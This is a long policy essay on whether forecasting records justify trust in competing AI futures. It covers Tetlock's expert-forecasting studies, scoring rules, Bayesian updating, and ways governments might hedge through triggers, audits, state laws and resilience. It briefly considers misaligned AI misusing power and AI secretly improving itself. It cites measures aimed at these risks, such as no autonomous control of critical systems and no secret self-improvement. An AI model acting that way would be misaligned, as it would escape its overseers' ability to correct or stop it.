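Tetlock published his first large study in 2005 as a book, *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 people whose work involved some forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and promised them anonymity. Collins describes the method in *Expert Political judgment*. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing its position, keeping it or strengthening it, and the expert divided ten points among them according to how likely they seemed. Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and discrimination. Experts were well calibrated if the events they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. They discriminated well if they gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't.

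Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from experts over nearly twenty years. Gardner and Tetlock give the results in Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011). The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. The experts' politics, qualifications and access to secret information made no difference to their accuracy, but their style of thinking did.

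Tetlock called the experts with one big idea hedgehogs and those who combined several ideas foxes, after a line of ancient Greek poetry. Hedgehogs applied their idea to every subject and often called things certain or impossible. Foxes drew on many sources and were willing to say "maybe". The foxes beat random guessing, and sometimes the more-of-the-same rule, though not by much. The hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, and the Long Now Foundation (2007) reports that they did especially badly on long-term forecasts. These results count against grand narratives, which are mostly long-term forecasts by people with one big idea.

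The study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that the experts had no prize to win and no reputation at stake, so they may not have tried very hard. Most of the questions covered one to five years, while the forecasts of Fukuyama and of Narayanan and Kapoor cover decades. The open-mindedness explanation is also in some doubt, because a later study cited in fp21's review of forecasting research, *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, found that people who described themselves as open-minded were no more accurate than others.

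Hedgehogs also have defenders. In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Gardner and Tetlock accept that when something really surprising happens, some hedgehog has usually predicted it. But hedgehogs also raise a lot of false alarms, and Gardner and Tetlock call it a value judgement whether the occasional hit is worth them. Someone who thinks an unforeseen takeoff would be a catastrophe can reasonably put up with more false alarms than someone who worries about needless regulation.

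Another defence is that hedgehogs make conditional forecasts, of the form "if governments do this, that will follow", which Tetlock's questions didn't capture. These are very hard to score, because a forecaster can always say that the government didn't quite do what the forecast assumed. Mearsheimer's 1990 forecast of a violent Europe, for example, assumed the end of NATO. Poast concludes in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* (2023) that the forecast was quite accurate. That is too generous, because NATO survived and so the forecast is untested.

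### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997, scored in 2022

Tetlock had also asked a few people about the more distant future, and by 2022 he could check their answers. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scores forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, from Pakistan to Sweden, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged how likely war, negotiation or a breakaway movement was to change various national borders. Some forecasters specialised in the subject, and the rest were highly educated people from other fields.

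The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The specialists did clearly better on nuclear weapons, averaging 0.034 against 0.057 for the others. On borders there was no real difference, with the specialists averaging 0.097 and the others 0.092.

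The table shows some of the average 25-year nuclear forecasts, which the same team published in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024).

| Country | Specialists | Others | Became a declared nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Japan | 5% | 10% | No |

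The specialists' advantage also lasted. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25 for telling future nuclear powers from the rest, while the others' score fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups' scores fell from 0.86 to about 0.75.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that expertise helps when causes are regular enough to learn but not so regular that everyone already knows them. This could explain why it helped with nuclear weapons and not with borders. A country needs particular materials, money and a strong motive to build a bomb, and specialists know what to look for. Borders change for many local reasons, and hardly anyone is an expert on both Sri Lanka and Quebec.

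A grand narrative of AI makes predictions about both technology and politics. Computing power grows fairly regularly, and people who study it closely probably know more about its future than the rest of us. Expertise probably helps much less in predicting whether Congress will license AI models or Beijing will start a national AGI project. A forecaster can therefore deserve trust on the technology and very little on the politics. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario fits this pattern, since it was much better on technology than on society, but it is only one case.

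Tetlock and colleagues also suggest that the non-specialists reasoned like neorealists, who expect any threatened state that can build a bomb to want one, and that the better forecasters were "eclectic foxes". This is a guess, because they didn't measure anyone's style of thinking in this study. The study has other limits, most of which they acknowledge. It had only 15 nuclear specialists, who spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so most answers were zero. The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly, and the period turned out to be calm.

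A single event could have reversed the result. The nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within 25 years at 11%, and the others put it at 18%, so a war would have made the specialists look like the worse forecasters. Similarly, anyone who dismisses the chance of a sudden AI takeoff will look right every year until one happens, so years without one are weak evidence about the danger.

For rare disasters, the researchers recommend a logarithmic score, which penalizes complacency more than the Brier score does. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98 and one who gave it 10% gets 0.81. Lower is better, so the more careful forecaster does only slightly better. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 2.3, so the complacent forecaster does twice as badly.

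### Bets and scorecards

While writing up these results, Tetlock and colleagues noticed that neither side in their own dispute would ever have to give way. Sceptics about long-range forecasting could call the nuclear result a fluke, and optimists could blame the result on borders on the rushed conditions. They therefore proposed a procedure for rival schools of thought:

1. Each side learns to state the other's argument to the other's satisfaction.
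2. Both sides agree beforehand on which excuses they will not use.
3. Each side says how likely it thinks each possible result is, and how far each result would change its mind.

Each side would also nominate questions that it expects the other to find hard, so that neither can rig the test. Reviewers would then give each school two grades on a public scorecard, one for how hard it works to explain away bad results and one for whether its explanations lead to new, testable predictions. This would turn Lakatos's rule, which Vasquez used against the realists, into a routine check. It should also make it harder to use the familiar excuses that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually.

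The AI camps could do this fairly easily with the Metaculus match. If Narayanan and Kapoor on one side and Kokotajlo's group on the other each said before the next season how likely they think a clear AI victory is, they would know how much the result should change their views.

Famous forecasters have little reason to take part. As Gardner and Tetlock explain, a pundit who does badly loses face, and one who does well will probably still do no better than some of the audience. Even willing participants may not learn much. Tetlock and several colleagues tried a version of this with AI risk, described in *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates* (2025). People who feared an AI catastrophe this century and people who thought it very unlikely worked together to find the questions that divided them. Neither group moved much towards the other's view. The answer to one of the best questions they found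 that could be settled by 2030 was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap. This suggests bets are better at exposing false confidence about the next few years than at settling disputes about what will happen by 2100.

In *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024), Tetlock argues that even a long forecasting record is weak evidence about whether a theorist's theory is true, because a theory only predicts what happens if everything else stays the same, which it never does. The record does show how much to trust the theorist's claims about what a policy will achieve. Mearsheimer's mistake about Ukraine's nuclear weapons, for example, is weak evidence against realism, but it gives a minister good reason to be careful the next time Mearsheimer calls a policy hopeless.

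Tetlock's distinction protects theories somewhat too much. If no realist's forecast counted against realism, we could not find out that realism was wrong. A single theorist's mistakes are weak evidence against a theory, but when most people who apply it carefully make the same mistake, the theory is probably at fault.

### Multiplying the steps

Simple arithmetic can also show how much weight a story deserves. Suppose the takeoff story needs five things to happen:

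1. AI companies keep getting enough chips, money and electricity.
2. AI takes over all of their coding.
3. AI matches the best human researchers at deciding what to try.
4. Research then speeds up instead of running out of good ideas.
5. The result is superintelligence within a few years.

Suppose someone thinks each of the story's five steps is 80% likely, given that the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so it is more likely to be false than true even though each step is likely.

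Detail makes a story more convincing but less probable, and people easily miss the second effect. Gardner and Tetlock mention an experiment in which forecasters thought that a dam collapse causing mass drowning in California was more likely than mass drowning in California. It can't be more likely, since a dam collapse is only one way that many people could drown.

The best reply from defenders of a takeoff is that their five steps may not be the only path to superintelligence. AI might get there through sheer computing power without ever matching human research judgement, or companies might run short of chips, wait three years and carry on. In the same example, if there is a 25% chance of reaching superintelligence some other way when the first path fails, the total probability is 33% plus a quarter of the remaining 67%, or about 50%.

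This reply is correct, but people easily take it too far. *Mind Wide Open*, a post by the economist Bryan Caplan on Bet On It, describes another of Tetlock's experiments, in which experts imagined in detail the various ways Canada might break up or hold together. Afterwards, they rated every outcome as more likely, and their probabilities added up to 158% on average. Foxes who specialised in the subject made the worst mistakes. Anyone who lists extra paths to superintelligence should therefore also write down the probabilities of the other outcomes, including the dull ones, and check that all the probabilities add up to 100%.

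The multiplication can also be misused. A critic can split any story into twenty steps, call each one 80% likely and conclude that the story has a 1% chance. The method works only if the conclusion needs every step and each step's probability is estimated as if the earlier steps had happened. An AI that did all the coding, for example, would probably be much closer to matching the best researchers than today's AI is.

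Similar arithmetic applies to the diffusion narrative, which requires change to stay gradual every year. If the chance of a takeoff were 5% a year, the chance of twenty years without one would be about 36% (0.95^20). Tetlock and colleagues found that many of their forecasters underestimated how quickly small risks add up.

An outcome with a 33% chance of happening can still deserve most of a government's attention. The economist John Cochrane argues in Cato Unbound's *In Defense of the Hedgehogs* (2011) that people should insure against an event based on how painful it would be as well as how probable it is.

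### Updating on an observation

New evidence should change the weights by the amount Bayes' rule gives. For example, an official might give the takeoff narrative a weight of 0.3, the diffusion narrative 0.5, and "neither", which covers possibilities such as a long stall in AI progress, 0.2. The official then learns that AI has roughly doubled the pace of research at a leading company. The official estimates how probable that news was under each of the three, multiplies each weight by the corresponding probability, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

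| | Takeoff | Diffusion | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Probability of the news, if the narratives differ sharply | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Weight after | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Probability of the news, if they differ mildly | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight after | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

In the sharp case, the products are 0.18, 0.10 and 0.06. Dividing each by their sum, 0.34, gives the new weights, and takeoff becomes the leading narrative. In the mild case, the official learns the same news but still thinks diffusion is most likely.

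The two cases differ in what the official thinks the diffusion narrative implies. A takeoff believer would say that Narayanan and Kapoor expected outside limits to hold back this kind of speed-up, so the news was unlikely on their view. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that their view allowed for it, because a company using its own AI on its own research is the easiest kind of adoption. The dispute over how far to update is about what the narrative predicted, so it helps to write the probabilities down before the news arrives.

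How far a piece of news should shift belief between two narratives depends only on the ratio of its probabilities under each. Sharp disagreement gives a likelihood ratio of 3 between takeoff and diffusion, because 0.6 is three times 0.2, while mild disagreement gives only 1.3. News that a narrative's believers didn't expect can still support it. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's figures implied that November. If a believer in diffusion would have given it 1%, the speed-up should still have moved both the project and the believer towards takeoff. A narrative vague enough to fit any news has a ratio close to 1 whatever happens, so no news can make it much more or less likely.

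Reports should count as separate evidence only if they could have gone wrong separately. Three independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would have a combined ratio of 27, enough to overturn most people's starting views. METR's estimate and the surveys of Anthropic's staff are not independent in this sense.

The table omits the race narrative because weights can add up to 1 only if the options exclude each other, and the United States and China could race during a takeoff or during decades of gradual change. Someone who wants to include the race can do a second calculation, with "race" and "no race" as the options, or give a weight to each of the six combinations. Even without the race, the categories need care because AI could improve explosively inside the laboratories while the rest of the economy adopts it slowly, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in a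 RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. In the table, that combination counts as takeoff.

### Does the post-1989 record carry over?

The forecasts of Fukuyama, Mearsheimer, Huntington and Kaplan should make people cautious about the AI narratives, partly because bold forecasts are more likely to become famous. Between 1989 and 1994, plenty of scholars must have written that several causes would matter and the result was unclear, but hardly anyone rereads them. Levine, in *on hedgehogs and foxes*, compares a big idea to a brand, because people come back to its owner to hear it again even if they disagree. In *Superforecasting*, which Luckbox's *The Cost of Overconfidence* quotes, Tetlock and Gardner make a similar point about the media, that a confident yes or no is more satisfying than a maybe. An AI narrative that reaches a minister's desk has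 been selected in the same way, so its prominence is no evidence that it is right.

Stories with a single main cause also hold up poorly over time. The post-1989 accounts each explained one period well and the next one poorly. In related research by Tetlock, reported in fp21's review, forecasters whose views fell midway between realism and institutionalism (which stresses rules and cooperation) were more accurate than those at either end.

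The comparison has weaknesses, though. In Cato Unbound's *Fox-Hedging or Knowing* (2011), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita insists that a fair test must compare rates of success and failure instead of collecting failures. Four famous accounts are also a very small sample. If grand stories of this kind proved right a third of the time, there would still be about a 20% chance that all four would fail, so even four clear failures would be weak evidence about the fifth story.

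The four accounts were also largely rivals, so most of them had to fail, however good the thinking behind them was. The record does show a problem with how confident people were in them. If four rivals are each 80% sure of their own story, their probabilities add up to 320%, and at least some of them must be badly overconfident. Similarly, AI takeoff and diffusion, as the table defines them, can't both be right, so if one camp is 90% sure of the first and the other is 90% sure of the second, at least one camp is far too confident.

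The biggest difference is how quickly forecasters get feedback. Mearsheimer waited more than twenty years for Russia to attack Ukraine, but researchers publish new measurements of AI every month, so AI forecasters can correct themselves. Kokotajlo's group moved its dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. Hedgehogs usually don't revise their forecasts like this, but weather forecasters do, and with constant feedback they are among the best calibrated professionals anyone has studied.

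But the monthly measurements cover only part of the narrative. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as fairly robust signals, and specific dates for AGI and forecasts of economic effects as weak ones. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it hasn't arrived, and skill at forecasting next year's test scores may not transfer to predicting it. Surveys of experts don't inspire much confidence either. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date by which machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour, which is nearly the same event, was 2116, 69 years later.

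The post-1989 record therefore applies best to claims about politics and society, which people can't measure monthly, and worst to claims about technology. So it casts the most doubt on the race narrative, because so much of that narrative is about what governments will do.

Even there, the comparison bears only on how sure to be, not on which story to believe. Take two ministers, one of whom gives takeoff a probability of 0.85, diffusion 0.10 and neither 0.05, while the other gives takeoff 0.10 and diffusion 0.85. Suppose the failures of the 1990s persuade each of them to move halfway towards equal weights. The first ends up with 0.59 for takeoff and 0.22 for diffusion, and the second with the reverse. Halfway is only a guess at the right amount, but a move of any size would make both ministers less certain without showing which was closer to the truth. An official who cites Huntington's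 mistakes as a reason to ignore *AI 2027* has the same reason to be less sure of *AI as Normal Technology*.

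## How can policy hedge between narratives?

A government that can't tell which narrative is right can still look for policies that would have tolerable results under any of them. Jake Sullivan, who wanted the largest possible lead over China in chips when he was President Biden's national security adviser, now recommends something like this. In January 2026, he and Tal Feldman warned in *Foreign Affairs* against betting on a single story about AI. Their essay, which Kritik Bakış republished as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the future into eight worlds, according to whether AI reaches superintelligence, whether followers can catch up easily, and whether China is really racing. If catching up is easy, the United States gains most by getting its systems adopted abroad before its rivals do. If it is hard, protecting the hardware and know-how behind the leading models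 matters more. According to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, they want policymakers to take one world as a base case and test each policy against more dangerous ones.

### Planning without a forecast

Robust decision making is the most developed method of this kind. Researchers at RAND worked it out around 2000, and water managers have used it where nobody can agree on how dry the climate will get. Instead of predicting the future and then choosing the best policy for it, analysts do the following:

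1. They start with a policy that the government is already considering.
2. They calculate how it performs in hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
3. They look for what the futures in which it fails have in common.
4. They change the policy to deal with those failures, and run it again.

Policymakers who hedge between narratives end up with a policy that is rarely the best in any single future but does acceptably in most. They also know which futures it would still fail in.

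Nobody has a model of AI and society good enough to simulate thousands of futures, so AI planners write out a few by hand. In AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), Turner and Kokotajlo suggest trying to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better. They think many proposals for handling AGI fail this test. For example, a plan might have the government step in once a company's AI becomes dangerous. Anyone who writes that out has to decide who notices the danger, whether the company tells anyone, which law lets officials act and how long the court case lasts. But a writer can make almost any policy succeed by choosing a convenient plot, so it would be better if a policy's opponents wrote some of the stories.

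A signpost is an observation that planners choose in advance as a sign that they need to change course. Britain's plan for protecting London from floods works this way. Nobody knows how fast the sea will rise, so the Environment Agency keeps measuring it and intends to decide around 2040 whether to replace the Thames Barrier. It set that date by working backwards from about 2070, when whatever it chooses has to be in operation. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants face a crisis that is also a signpost on the way to transformative AI, and have to work out how the United States should respond.

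An if-then commitment attaches a response to the signpost. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) defines it as a rule that takes effect only when a specified trigger occurs. AI companies already make such commitments. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than earlier models because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. So a trigger can work, but here the company wrote the rule, judged whether its own model had triggered it, and could have changed it at any time.

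Sarma and colleagues give contradictory advice about triggers in their RAND report. The summary calls for concrete ones, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself or automating more than half of AI research. A later chapter warns against automatic trip wires, since AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy barely changed. But nobody had promised to do anything when AI passed those thresholds, so the lack of action is little evidence of how officials would treat triggers that come with a planned response.

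Choosing the threshold is a harder problem. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind R1. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, and they accept that this gives unelected officials a lot of power. At a meeting that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) held with two members of Congress, participants wanted to drop benchmarks and look at what systems can do, such as automate research or work alone for long periods.

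### A worked example

Suppose a government has three options. Strict controls would impose licences and limits on training runs now. An adoption drive would spread AI through the economy as fast as possible with few rules. The hedge would also promote adoption, but would pay for close monitoring of the leading companies and bring in controls when agreed triggers occur. The losses below are invented and include the harm from doing too little and from doing too much.

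| Policy | Loss if takeoff comes | Loss if change is gradual | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict controls | 20 | 40 | 35 |
| Adoption drive | 100 | 5 | 80 |
| Hedge with triggers | 45 | 12 | 25 |

If *p* is the probability of a takeoff, the expected losses are:

- strict controls: 20*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 − 20*p*
- adoption drive: 100*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + 95*p*
- hedge: 45*p* + 12(1 − *p*) = 12 + 33*p*

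The hedge beats the adoption drive when *p* is above 7/62 (about 0.11) and beats strict controls when *p* is below 28/53 (about 0.53), so officials can disagree widely about takeoff and still agree on the hedge. At *p* = 0.3, the expected losses are 34 for strict controls, 33.5 for the adoption drive and 21.9 for the hedge.

Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best policy for the future that occurs. If change is gradual, the best policy loses 5 and strict controls lose 40, so strict controls have a regret of 35. The hedge has the smallest worst-case regret of the three policies, 25, although it is not the best policy in either future.

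Narayanan and Kapoor reject expected-loss calculations about AI risk because the probabilities have no basis in similar past events and vary between forecasters by orders of magnitude. Comparing regrets avoids that problem because it needs no probabilities. Their other objection still applies, that nobody knows the losses either, or sometimes even whether a policy would help or harm. That is a good reason not to give a minister a table like this as an answer, but the table is still useful for finding out which assumption the answer depends on.

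This comparison assumes that the triggers work in time. If they fire too late, the hedge loses 90 in a takeoff, and its expected loss becomes 12 + 78*p*. It then beats the adoption drive only when *p* is above 0.41 and strict controls only when *p* is below 0.29, so it is never the best choice. Its worst regret rises to 70, twice that of strict controls. If the triggers have an even chance of working in time, the hedge is best only when *p* is between about 0.18 and 0.37.

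A hedge therefore works only if a government gets more warning time than it needs to respond. Winter and Bullock note that governments take years to recruit experts, arrange secure testing and pass suitable laws, so a government that starts when the danger is obvious has probably started too late. The Centre for Future Generations recommends deeper technical expertise in government, faster policy processes and numerical forecasts, all of which would shorten the response. Governments have less control over how much warning they get. Even the AI Futures Project, which follows the pace of AI research more closely than any ministry does, was surprised by how much that research had sped up by November 2026.

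### What both camps support

In their joint statement in Asterisk, Kokotajlo's side and Narayanan and Kapoor say what they expect by 2029 and list policies that all five signatories want whichever side is right. The table gives the main policies and why each side would want them.

| Measure | If takeoff comes | If change is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and independent audits | Outsiders learn that AI is speeding up research | Regulators learn where products fail |
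| Technical expertise in government | Officials can react in weeks | Officials write rules that fit how people use AI |
| No autonomous AI control of critical systems | A misaligned AI has less power to misuse | An unreliable AI does less damage |
| No secret, rapid self-improvement | Governments have a chance to intervene | The rule costs little, because there is little to hide |

They also want more alignment research, stronger whistleblower protection and legal safe harbours for independent safety researchers. They agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not rely on alignment alone.

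Part of this agreement is temporary. Kokotajlo's side expects methods of controlling AI other than alignment to fail as systems become superhuman, so it considers solving alignment essential by then. It also thinks people might one day hand important decisions to AIs that have proved trustworthy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep controlling AI by methods other than alignment.

The ban on autonomous control covers nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies and government decisions. The rule is clear enough for nuclear weapons, but much less clear for a technology company whose AI writes most of the code while people approve it. At some point approval becomes a formality, and the statement includes no test for when that has happened.

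Anthropic's cuts to METR's report show how hard it will be to prevent secrecy, even at a company that lets in outside evaluators. Winter and Bullock offer a partial solution. They distinguish transparency, which means publishing information, from reporting, which means giving it to a government office that can keep it confidential. A rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department every few months about their safety tests and security. The companies asked for changes but didn't object to the basic idea. The proposal lapsed after Trump revoked the order behind it.

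### The state laws of 2026

Most of the binding American rules that follow the joint list come from states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects some whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

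Supporters of all three narratives have reasons to accept these laws. Narayanan and Kapoor include incident reports and whistleblower protection among the measures that help whatever happens. For people who expect a takeoff, the most valuable rule may be SB 53's requirement that large developers send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. People who believe in a race can accept the laws because they don't slow anyone's training, and because SB 53 makes companies explain how they protect unreleased model weights, which Aschenbrenner thought were badly protected. The Trump administration has nevertheless tried to override state AI laws, partly because it doesn't want companies to face fifty sets of rules. Winter and Bullock share that worry, but think state laws are a decent substitute for a federal one if they match each other.

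The laws cost little, but they are a weak hedge. SB 53's new whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job involves catastrophic risk, so it leaves out an engineer on another team who notices something alarming. New York's fines for a first violation reach $1 million, which OpenAI earned in under half an hour at its late-2025 rate of revenue. The Illinois audits start in 2028, which is sensible if change is gradual, but in their November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. The main gap is that the laws provide signposts without responses. If a company reported tomorrow that its models were improving themselves at an alarming rate, officials would know, but none of the three laws specifies what they must do next.

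### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor hedge mainly through resilience measures, which they sort into four groups. Three are "no regret" policies, which help whichever narrative is right: protecting institutions such as the free press, building technical and political capacity, and direct defences such as early warning systems. They also recommend the fourth group, which includes open models and competition between regulators. These measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, so the case for them depends on Narayanan and Kapoor's own narrative.

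They defended the approach in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their view of jobs but not of safety, because even AI developers don't know what dangerous abilities their models will have. They concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. The slow diffusion that protects jobs therefore offers little protection against hackers.

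Narayanan and Kapoor propose strengthening the targets of attacks. Someone who uses AI to plan a biological attack still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and master laboratory skills. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and hire experts to attempt an attack with AI's help and report the gaps they find. These measures would also work against a terrorist who never used AI. In software, automatic bug-finding tools have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders made them routine because they could run them on their own systems first. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that attackers had the upper hand for a while during the internet's early worms, and that schools, hospitals and small agencies are badly defended now. Resilience seems a strong defence against many medium-sized attacks, but a much weaker one against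 an AI that finds new kinds of attack faster than hospitals can install updates.

They also explain why governments haven't paid for resilience. It needs Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of hospitals and firms to act, while restricting an AI company takes one decision by the executive branch. That makes restriction tempting, as the Commerce Department showed in June 2026 when it used export controls against two Anthropic models.

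### RAND's search for common ground

RAND published several proposals in 2026 for people who disagree about AGI. In the most general, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity needs a way of living with AI in which people keep meaningful control over their lives, and a security order stable enough to let countries build that way of living. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese version for Fudan University, picks out the claim that the United States and China both want to avoid futures in which they lose the capacity for self-determination. It is encouraging that a Chinese institute found the proposal worth translating, but hardly anyone would disagree with it, so it does little to help a government choose between policies.

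In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than race to build AGI or slow its development. They took inspiration from the Cold War, when missiles that could survive a surprise attack made such an attack pointless.

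Their idea would change the game in which two countries choose whether to race for AGI or hold back. In the version described earlier, a country that held back while its rival raced scored 0, so it would do better to race if it thought the chance of its rival racing was above one third. If resilience raised that score to 1, the threshold would rise to one half. Each country could then be more suspicious of its rival and still hold back. This works only if a country can withstand a rival's superintelligence, which Aschenbrenner would deny.

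Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues for resilience to people who want to win. He expects accidents to become a normal part of using AI, so the winner will be the country with the largest benefits after subtracting the losses from accidents. If a leader gains 100 a year from AI and loses 40 to accidents, while a follower starts two years later, gains the same and loses only 20, both will have accumulated 480 eight years after the leader started. From then on, the follower will be ahead. Jackson limits this argument to futures between extreme abundance and extinction. It would fail if the leader could use its two-year lead to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

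### Where hedging fails

Some choices have no middle option. The Centre for Future Generations describes a fictional company that tries to publish a powerful model safely. It releases the weights, keeps back the software that turns the model into a reliable agent, and adds protections against tampering. Other people soon build their own agent software, and within months a research group removes the protections. Criminals use the modified model, and governments ban the publication of such models too late to recall this one. Real companies face the same problem. They could wait a year before publishing to give defenders time, but this achieves little if a competitor publishes a similar model in the meantime.

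A compromise on chip controls may have the disadvantages of both restricting and selling chips. This is a risk even though controls look easier to divide, because a government can choose which chips to sell and to whom. Trump's decision to let China buy Nvidia's H200 but not better chips was a setback for people who wanted to deny China chips. It also failed to satisfy people who wanted China to depend on American chips, because Chinese customers ordered few. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that compromise between the narratives generally won't work, and call export controls a modest measure that can't keep dangerous abilities scarce for more than a few months.

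A hedge can also put most of its losses on one group. The table adds up losses as if one person bore them all, but under gradual change the hedge's loss of 12 might fall mostly on start-ups that can't afford lawyers, while everyone shares the benefit. Sarma and colleagues add that people notice the harm from too little caution but rarely notice the inventions that too much caution prevented. Winter and Bullock avoid much of this problem by having taxpayers fund almost unlimited spending on preparation. They argue that even a 5% chance of helping with so large a change would justify the cost. But the same argument would justify any programme whose supporters could claim a small chance of preventing a catastrophe.

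The most serious problem is that a hedge with triggers favours the status quo. Until a trigger fires, companies carry on, and the people who want to stop them have to prove that something has changed. By then the companies are richer and more of the economy depends on them. Winter and Bullock openly prefer to avoid heavy regulation at first, arguing that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. A government could reverse the default, for instance by letting companies automate AI research for six months at a time, renewable only if inspectors approve. That would protect better against a missed signal, but it is close to the licensing that supporters of the hedge want to postpone.

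### The case for committing

Advocates of an early slowdown think the late-trigger example is the realistic one. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that uncertainty about AGI is no excuse for failing to take precautions before it is too late. RAND's *Research and Commentary* page similarly warns that AGI won't allow the time for adaptation that nuclear strategy did. Advocates can add that waiting makes a later slowdown harder. Every year there are more chips to track and better algorithms to run on them, so a treaty that inspectors could verify in 2027 might be unworkable by 2030. Plan A, with its joint American and Chinese control of chips, would also take years to set up, so a government that waits for proof of a takeoff before negotiating would probably have no treaty when it needed one.

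The usual reply is that a slowdown also has irreversible costs. Winter and Bullock compare it to the overregulation of nuclear power, which they think led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution that reactors could have prevented. They also expect authoritarian states to continue AI research if democracies stop. The nuclear comparison is a fair warning about badly designed rules. It is less persuasive against a pause that both countries can verify and later lift, though nobody has yet shown that such a pause is possible.

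Advocates of speed also think hesitation is the main danger. The essay *AI is not normal technology* argues that because AI is so unusual, the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report on the full range of AI futures, lists economic and military decline from slow adoption as a risk, but it also lists the loss of human control over decisions from too much adoption. Power stations and research programmes take years to build, and investors will charge more to finance a data centre that might be closed if a trigger is met. Sarma and colleagues accept this point for research, computing infrastructure and training, which they would support continuously regardless of forecasts.

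A government can commit to building AI infrastructure and still regulate AI companies. For example, it can guarantee a power station for thirty years while requiring audits of the company that buys the electricity. The case for speed is strongest for investments like power stations, which are useful in almost any future. It is weakest for dropping safety tests, which saves little time if AI develops slowly and removes a warning of danger if AI develops quickly.
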